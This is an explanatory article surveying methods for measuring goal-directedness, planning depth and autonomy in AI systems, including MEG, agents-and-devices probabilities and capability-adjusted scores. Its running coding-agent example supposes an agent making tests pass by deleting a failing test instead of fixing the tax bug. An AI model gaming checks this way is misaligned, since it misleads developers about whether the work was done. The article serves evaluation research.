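# Measuring goal-directedness, planning horizon and autonomy in AI systems

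## What it means to measure agency

In AI research, agency is a loose term for the properties that distinguish systems that act from systems that only answer. Researchers have put most effort into measuring three of these properties. Goal-directedness is how strongly a system's behaviour centres on reaching some outcome. Planning depth is the number of future steps the system considers when choosing the next one. Autonomy is how much the system acts without human involvement.

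Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a program in which a language model can read files, edit them and run commands, to fix a web shop that charges sales tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code. The agent reads the code, changes a function, runs the tests, changes the function again, and reports a fix after twenty minutes. To measure its goal-directedness, we ask whether it pursued the fix or just deleted the failing test. For its planning horizon, we ask whether it worked out, before changing the tax function, that the invoicing module calls the same function. For its autonomy, we ask how often the developer had to approve a command, answer a question or correct a wrong turn. These properties need not go together. One agent can plan many steps ahead to make the test pass by any means, and another can work alone for an hour with no plan beyond its next command.

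Several groups want numerical measures of these properties. A developer comparing two releases of a coding agent wants to know whether the newer one needs less supervision, and a safety team wants warning before a system can carry out a long and harmful task alone. Regulators also need to tell higher levels of autonomy from lower ones. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk, and *Recital 111* lists the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" among the criteria. According to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive in that designation.

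### Model, scaffold and agent

People do not agree on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare two current definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. A rigid script that calls a model at fixed points and reliably completes its task could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because the model doesn't direct the process. Lassiter and Bent prefer to grade systems on five dimensions of "agenticness": environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency of memory, context and intent over time. They do not include planning as a separate dimension.

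Three plain terms are enough for measurement. The model is the trained network on its own. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. The agent is the model and scaffold together.

The distinction matters when someone reports a score. The same model could work on the tax bug in two scaffolds, one that returns the full error message after each failed test and allows fifty attempts, and another that returns only "failed" and stops after three. The first agent will look more persistent, and probably more far-sighted. *PACE* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to predict agents' scores, reports that agent benchmarks can be sensitive to the design of the scaffold (also called a "harness") and to noise in the environment. So a claim like "model M has an autonomy of forty minutes" leaves out much of what produced the result, including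 the scaffold, the tasks and, for autonomy in particular, the person working with the agent.

### What a system can do, tends to do and may do

Suppose the coding agent fixes the tax bug and an evaluator records "twenty minutes, zero interventions". That result could have different explanations. The agent may be able to fix such bugs unaided. It may be inclined to keep going where an equally able agent would stop and ask which tax rule applies. Or the developer may have switched off the approval prompts and left.

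Capability is what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This is hard to test because an evaluator sees only performance, and a failure may mean that the system lacks the ability or that the test didn't bring it out.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put it. It needs different mathematics from capability, because more of a tendency is not always better. The standard psychometric model of ability gives the probability of success on a task as

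$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the system, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. Success only ever rises with $\theta$. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace the single difficulty with a lower and an upper limit:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

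Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the model reduces to the ability model. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but a reckless chooser would take the chance of $500 and a timid one would take the certain $10.

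Some of what people call autonomy is useful only up to a point. A coding agent that never asks questions will eventually fix the wrong thing, and one that asks before every edit saves no work. How often an agent should ask depends on the task, which is a reason to distrust any scale that always counts fewer questions as progress.

Tests of propensity can easily end up measuring capability when their items vary in difficulty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore wrote easy items, on which a failure more plausibly reflects a tendency. They report that propensity and capability together predicted success on held-out tasks better than either did alone. But they produced the different propensity levels by prompting models towards them, which better supports the claim that a tendency can be set and then measured than the claim that an unprompted model has a stable one. *PropensityBench* (2025)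 gives an agent a safe tool and a harmful tool that would both complete the task, so that its choice shows inclination. Capability can still affect that choice, since an agent that cannot recognise the harmful tool as harmful may pick it without any inclination to harm.

Permission, meaning what users let a system do, is clearest in records of real use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions waive this requirement entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the rate exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. The rate could rise this much without any change in the model or in individual users' attitudes, since the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff,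 the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better model, more trusting staff and a better product could each have reduced interventions, and the count alone is not enough to separate their effects.

Anthropic reads its figures as a sign of "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It compares them with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. The five hours are a person's working time, while the 42 minutes are the model's running time, so an agent that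 did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would produce the same figures with no overhang.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes a similar distinction. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires providers to consider a model's propensities and "affordances" (what its circumstances make possible) as well as its capabilities. What a model is permitted to do falls under affordances.

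### Reliability

Nobody can observe goal-directedness or planning depth directly. Psychologists faced the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. A construct is the property one wants to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An operationalization is the procedure that turns the construct into something to count. For example, one operationalization of hunger is to count the hours since the last meal. Cronbach and Meehl explain that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues would reject this measure because it doesn't account for how much energy the animal has spent. Measuring autonomy by minutes without human input has much the same weakness, because it doesn't account for what the agent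 did in those minutes.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same agent may fix the tax bug in one run and break the invoices in the next. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, because an agent with a true success rate of 50% will succeed anywhere from three to seven times in about nine out of ten such trials. A different sample of bugs would also change the score. When someone has to judge whether the agent "kept to its goal", the judges can differ. In a check by Romero and colleagues, a model rating test items matched the intended range of levels exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

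Small differences in procedure between repetitions of a test can also change its results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reran 14 tests that HELM, an established collection of benchmarks, had already run on some of the same models. On ten of the tests, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four, which required free-form answers to match a label exactly, the correlation was 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. Only three models overlapped, so both correlations are rough, but the difference between them is large.

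### Construct validity

A measurement can be repeatable without capturing the property it is named after. The extent to which it captures that property is its construct validity. For example, everyone who counts the words in the plan an agent writes before editing a file will get the same total, but that total may reflect wordiness rather than planning.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate how to argue that a test measures a particular trait. In their example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a tester tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, since X might instead measure academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with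 social class or vocational aims. Together, the strong and near-zero correlations support the anxiety interpretation and make ambition an unlikely explanation.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into two checks that are still standard. Convergent validity requires that different measures of one property agree, and discriminant validity requires that measures of different properties do not agree too closely. They place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. They also argue that every test is a "trait-method unit", a blend of the property and the way it is measured, so separating the two influences requires measuring several properties with several methods.

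In a 1937 study of drives in animals, the experimenter measured hunger and thirst with an activity wheel and again with an obstruction box. Hunger on the wheel correlated 0.87 with thirst on the wheel, about as highly as each measure correlated with its own repetition, but only 0.48 with hunger in the box. To a large extent, the wheel was measuring how the animals behaved in wheels. The same could easily happen if one language model graded the transcripts of a hundred coding sessions for both goal-directedness and planning depth. A correlation of 0.9 between the two grades might reflect a real link between the properties, or a tendency of the grader to score them alike.

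Desai and colleagues ran both checks on current AI tests, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks (48 after exclusions). Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias or refusal often agreed only weakly with others under the same label. Benchmarks for reasoning and for knowledge had the opposite problem, ranking models about as similarly across the two labels as within either. Scoring format also affected the results, much as the activity wheel did. When the researchers regressed the agreement between pairs of benchmarks on shared concept and shared format, format had the larger coefficient (0.275 against 0.138). When they coded format only as whether a language model did the grading, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of shared concept vanished.

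These results do not show that the individual benchmarks are flawed. The concept labels are broad and partly the researchers' own, and weak agreement may mean that "bias" covers several distinct things. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which raises a strong model's scores on nearly every test. For measures of agency, this last point matters most. A measure of goal-directedness that ranks models in the same order as any test of general ability gives no reason to think it measures a separate property.

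Most benchmarks have not had this kind of scrutiny. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The review credited 53.4% with evidence of construct validity, a generous count because it includes articles that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a difference in scores reflected the models or variation between runs.

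There is also no agreed standard of agency against which to check a new measure. Cronbach and Meehl had doubts about expert judgement, the obvious candidate. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because he straightened a desk blotter, which is no better a sample of rigidity than the test the rating was supposed to check. Their solution draws on the history of the thermometer, which was first checked against the human sense of hot and cold. The mercury column replaced that sense as the standard because observers agreed on its readings, melting points came out nearly constant on it, and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands. A measure of planning or autonomy could likewise start from people's judgements of transcripts and later take precedence over them, if it revealed regularities of its own, for example by predicting which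 agents will fail when a bug spans ten files instead of one.

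## Goal-directedness as how well a goal predicts behaviour

Several formal measures of goal-directedness build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the extent that assuming them helps us predict what it does. We predict a planet's motion from its physical properties and the laws of physics, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. With an animal or a person, we usually take the intentional stance, which means we treat it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. On this account, having goals is a matter of degree, and we can attribute goals to a system without finding them inside it.

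The intentional stance adds nothing to our explanation of a falling stone. Supposing that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature drops below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at the other extreme. It picks strong moves even without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

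### The probability that a system is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison of descriptions into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps its recent inputs directly to outputs ("wall ahead, turn right"), or as an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal. Each family of descriptions gives a probability to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the rules or goals in the family. If $M_g$ is the probability under the agent family and $M_d$ the probability under the device family, and both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

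$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had only four goals, one per balloon, and allowed for any rate of mistakes. In the device family, each move depended on the cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves for each, so the family covers about $10^{14}$ fixed rules. Because the device family allows for so many behaviours, it can't give a high probability to any one of them, so a short, direct trip to a balloon favours the agent family.

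The table gives the negative log of each family's probability for some of the trajectories, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
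| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The gap of 6.85 for the direct trip to the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because simple reactions can't easily produce even a clumsy route there.

The results in the last two rows depend heavily on which descriptions are available. The triangle that changed its mind scored 30.3 with an agent family that allows goals to change. When goals had to stay fixed, the agent family scored 92.1 and the device family won. For the random walk, the method gives a 92% probability of a device, but assigning equal probability to each of the four moves would have scored 138.6, better than either family. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so a poor description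 can get a high probability just because the other is slightly worse.

Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative because the probability depends on the observer's prior assumptions. They also consider a broader device family that contains every possible computer program, with longer programs less likely. One of these programs can work out the best actions for any goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Penalising slow programs could restore the distinction between agents and devices, but then almost anything might look like an agent, because the agent family's planning isn't penalised. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, but the observer would still have to choose the size of the penalty.

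### Whether behaviour would change if its effects changed

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe. If we look only at what the rock does, the goal "stop the water" predicts its behaviour perfectly. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example to argue against Orseau and colleagues' definition. They also object that the definition can't work when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, since no goal can describe such a choice more briefly than stating the choice itself.

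"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

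In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. Changing the ice so that the mouse usually slips should also reverse its choice. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

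The test gives a less obvious answer for systems that were designed or trained. Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in the same way. The training process adapts to its environment, but the finished policy (the rule for choosing an action in each situation) generally doesn't, because its weights no longer change. Language models are a harder case. Their weights don't change during use either, but a coding agent can behave differently when its instructions describe a changed situation, so it could pass the test without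 retraining.

The test gives only a yes or no, while Dennett's idea allows for degrees. It also needs someone to say in advance which variables are "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and which are ordinary events, such as where the mouse lands. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

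MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make that last criticism and propose a continuous measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a utility function, which defines the goal by giving each outcome a numerical score. A system is goal-directed towards that utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising the function.

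To make such a prediction, we need to know how a system with this goal would behave, including one that pursues it badly. MacDermott and colleagues take every level of expected utility $u$ that some policy could achieve. At each level they choose the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as possible while still achieving $u$ on average. This choice avoids assuming anything about the system except its goal and how well it does. Together these policies form the set

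$$\Pi_U = \bigcup_{u} \; \underset{\pi' :\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] = u}{\arg\max}\; H(\pi')$$

where $H$ is entropy. MEG is the predictive score of the best policy in the set, minus the score of guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ runs over its decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information it has at each decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. A log score of 0 means perfect prediction, and more negative scores are worse.

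Their example is another mouse, this time on a floor without ice. It sees the cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth $+1$ and missing it $-1$. In a single decision like this, every policy in the set has the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where $\beta$, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the policy picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity it always chooses the best option. The probability of going towards the cheese is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when $\beta = \log 2$. The predictive score is then

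$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Random guessing scores $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is the maximum, 0.69.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently avoiding something is no more likely to be an accident than consistently getting it. They note that multiplying by the sign of the system's advantage over random behaviour would make this mouse's score negative.

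When a system makes a series of decisions, each action also has to count for what it makes possible later. The policies keep the same form, but a "soft" value replaces the immediate utility:

$$Q_{\beta,t}(d, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{d'} e^{\beta Q_{\beta,t+1}(d', s')}\right]$$

The logarithm is the value of the next decision if the system keeps making mistakes at the same rate. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to compute these values for one $\beta$, and then adjusts $\beta$. The slope of the predictive score with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]$, the real system's utility minus the model policy's. The algorithm therefore raises $\beta$ when the real system earns more utility than the model policy and lowers $\beta$ when it earns less. The score has a single peak, so this search finds the best $\beta$.

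Often we don't know which goal to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. MEG is then the highest score over a class of utility functions, which can include every function of some chosen target variables. In practice, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with $\beta$. This search can get stuck on a function that isn't the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

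### Three properties and a result about intermediate goals

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling a utility function doesn't change MEG. This matters because utility has no natural unit. A simpler use of the older method that MEG adapts would fix $\beta$ at 1, but then the score depends on the scale of the utilities. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the score is $-0.13$. Doubling the utilities raises it to $-0.018$, as though the same mouse had become more goal-directed. MEG avoids this by searching over $\beta$, so doubling the utilities only halves the best $\beta$.

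They also prove that MEG is at least zero, the score of a completely random policy, and at most the sum, over all decisions, of the log of the number of options. A policy reaches the upper limit when it is the only optimal one (or the only worst one). This limit grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable. If our mouse faced ten separate rooms and went to the cheese with probability 0.8 in each, its MEG would be 1.9, compared with 0.69 for a perfect mouse tested in one room. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer test can supply more evidence.

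The remaining property is that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no influence over. If its decisions can't affect the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy is the uniform one and MEG is zero.

Their result on intermediate goals applies to a system that affects an outcome $T$ only through another variable, $S$. More exactly, once we know $S$, the system's decisions give no further information about $T$. If we allow every utility function over $S$ and over $T$, the system's MEG towards $S$ is then at least as high as its MEG towards $T$. The proof takes any utility function over $T$ and assigns each value of $S$ the average utility that follows from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so a goal about $S$ supports any prediction that a goal about $T$ supports.

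This spares evaluators from following the consequences of an agent's actions indefinitely, because an agent that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week will also look goal-directed towards its state tomorrow. But the same result means that MEG can't separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The coding agent that fixes the sales tax bug, for example, affects customers' invoices only through the code. A high score for the final state of the code therefore doesn't show whether the agent aims for correct invoices or only for that state of the code.

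### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the system one extra square upwards. The system gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square and loses 1 for entering any other square.

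One experiment replaced a growing share of a good policy's actions with random ones. MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 when 10% of the actions were random to 0.20 at 50%, and to almost nothing at 70%. When the algorithm searched for the utility function itself, the scores were higher but also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.10 at the same three shares.

The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four.

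| Width of the goal | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Every policy in this table is optimal, but MEG for the true reward roughly halves as the goal widens, apart from a small rise at the end. When a goal is easy, many policies do well on it, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. MEG for an unknown utility function stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so the search can settle on a narrower goal, "reach those particular squares". That goal predicts the path much better than the true reward does.

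The table also shows that the search with an unknown utility gives only a lower bound. The search covers functions of the system's position, including the true reward, so a perfect search would score at least as high as the true reward. For the one-square goal, however, the search scored 34.3 and the true reward 37.8.

A more awkward result is the drop in MEG between the experiments, from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one that is random only 10% of the time. A likely reason is that MEG's model policies err mostly where errors do little harm, while the policies in the first experiment erred just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system whose mistakes don't follow MEG's pattern will score as less goal-directed than one that pursues the goal equally but errs in the way MEG assumes.

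### Sampling goals instead of searching for one

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They ask how much more often a policy would turn up if we generated policies by optimising random goals than if we generated policies at random:

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{optimal for a random reward function})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

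In a world with ten states and four actions there are about a million fixed policies, so random generation produces each one about once in a million tries. If optimising random rewards produces a certain policy five times in a million, that policy's score is about 5. This ratio is high when one policy satisfies many goals, whereas MEG is low when many policies satisfy one goal. A stricter version of the ratio uses sparse rewards, which are non-zero in only a few places, so a system has to look further ahead to do well on them.

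Counting over all reward functions is impossible in practice, so Xu and Rivera generate policies by both methods, mix them in equal numbers, and train a classifier to predict which method produced each one. If the classifier assigns probability $p$ that a policy came from optimising a reward, then $G = p/(1-p)$ for that policy.

They first tried this on 10,000 small random worlds in which the system could always stay where it was. The most useful feature for the classifier was how often a policy stayed put. Policies with high scores moved more often and went to states with more exits, which fits earlier theoretical work on optimal policies that keep more options available. But the classifier could not reliably separate policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for dense ones. In worlds with less structure, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly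 over all policies, so the classifier had little to learn from.

The next test used Taxi, a simple simulation in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate 50 policies trained on sparse rewards from 50 trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then sabotaged some working policies by changing 70 to 80 actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. These policies should have scored lower, but their ratings stayed roughly the same. The ratings also stayed the same when Xu and Rivera swapped actions but kept the taxi still wherever it had been still before. They concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting how often a policy stays in place. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the classifier was measuring its own method, much as the activity wheel did.

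Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to a language model, Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on maths problems, with a training signal from either every token of the text or one randomly chosen token, to stand in for dense and sparse rewards. A classifier that used the models' internal activations then correctly ranked models trained on a different set of maths problems by whether their signal came from one token, ten tokens or every token. This shows that the training signal leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, but not that the models trained on one token pursue goals more strongly, because Xu and Rivera assumed the link between sparse training and goal-directedness and did not test it. They describe the work as preliminary and say that finding examples with a known right answer is one of the main difficulties.

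### What a MEG score depends on

The score depends heavily on the variables we choose. If we measure a system's goal-directedness towards its own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because we can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If we leave out the variable that a system's goal is about, even a strongly goal-directed system gets a low score. The score can also depend on how finely we divide each variable.

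For the coding agent, this sensitivity is partly useful. If the agent makes the tests pass by deleting the one that fails, a goal defined over whether the tests pass would predict that behaviour well, while one defined over whether customers pay the right tax would predict it badly. MEG could detect this difference, but only if the evaluator had also measured whether the tax was right.

MEG also requires access to the environment. We can estimate the predictive score from recorded behaviour, but finding the model policies requires knowing what other actions would have led to. This is easy in a gridworld, but for a coding agent it means working out what would have happened after edits and commands the agent never tried. The computation may also become intractable in large environments, and MacDermott and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

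A system's score also depends on the situations in which we observe it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move takes them to different parts of the environment. A small change to a coding agent's prompt could have this effect if it made the agent start by reading the invoicing module rather than running the tests. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help distinguish a real goal from one that only happens to fit the situations observed.

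MEG also does not distinguish a weak goal from a weak ability. A mouse that badly wants cheese but can't see or smell it will move at random and score zero. Another kind of measure accounts for ability by dividing a system's performance by the performance its capabilities would allow.

These difficulties are greater for language models than for mice in grids. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which behaviour can in principle reveal an agent's goal: the observer sees everything, the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer can design new environments to test it in. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The agent may also be mistaken about its environment, and an observer who assumes it isn't will infer the wrong goal.

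### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of its objections are technical. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every way of walking is equally good for finding cheese, so walking at random looks the same as seeking cheese. The same happens if we replace the mouse with a stone that can't move, or the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

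MEG handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. In each case, all policies earn the same utility, so the only model policy is the random one and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the rule about influence may cover the stone, but object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of zero only means that the situation gives no evidence either way, which seems right for a mouse in a grid without cheese.

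Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. We can always specify a goal more finely, for example by asking whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat now or secure a meal for later, or whether it would accept the legal rights to the cheese instead. In the experiment, two versions of the goal may predict exactly the same movements. MEG then gives them the same score, and more data from the same grid won't separate them.

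Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that the method extends to several agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do and what the other expects. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation needed to find a solution grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem for measuring agents that work with people or with one another, though it affects how practical the measurement is more than how objective it is.

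They don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's approach, since their language-model classifier read activations rather than weights and generalised to a new dataset.

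They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. They prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour arises in multi-agent simulations, but accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

The people who devised these measures had already acknowledged much of this. Orseau and colleagues called their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness, so a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals. Two laboratories that use the same variables, environment and class of utility functions will get the same MEG value if they compute it correctly. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and no rule converts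 a MEG score for the goal "the tests pass" into a score for "customers pay the right tax".

So reporting only that an agent has a MEG of 20 tells the reader very little, and even a complete report can't distinguish goals that never conflict in the situations tested. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to create a conflict. For the coding agent, one of the project's tests could contain the wrong tax rate, so that the agent can write code that passes the tests or code that charges customers correctly, but not both.

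## Goal-directedness as use of available capability

A coding agent that fixes 60 out of 100 bugs may be a weak system that worked hard on all of them, or a strong system that could have fixed 90 but read only the first error message each time. Neither the success rate nor MEG distinguishes the two. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model crossing a grid chose optimal moves less often as the grid grew and the walls became denser. The researchers let it see the whole grid because even frontier models retrace their steps when they can see only part of one, which makes it hard to tell limited ability from weak pursuit of the goal.

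Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and colleagues (2025) tried to measure goal-directedness separately from capability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards the goal in its prompt. To measure this, they estimate what the model could achieve if it used its capabilities fully, based on its performance on small pieces of the same task.

### The score and a worked example

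Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R$ is the return, meaning the points a policy earns on the task. The policy $\pi$ is what the model actually does, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi_c^*$ is the best policy available to a system with capabilities $c$. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1.

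Suppose the task is to build the highest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 9.5, 8.5 and 4.5 cm tall. The possible towers are 18.0, 14.0 and 13.0 cm high, so a random choice gives 15.0 cm on average. Suppose also that the model can measure blocks well enough to find the two tallest every time, so its ceiling is 18.0 cm. If its towers actually average 17.1 cm, its score is

$$\frac{17.1 - 15.0}{18.0 - 15.0} = 0.7$$

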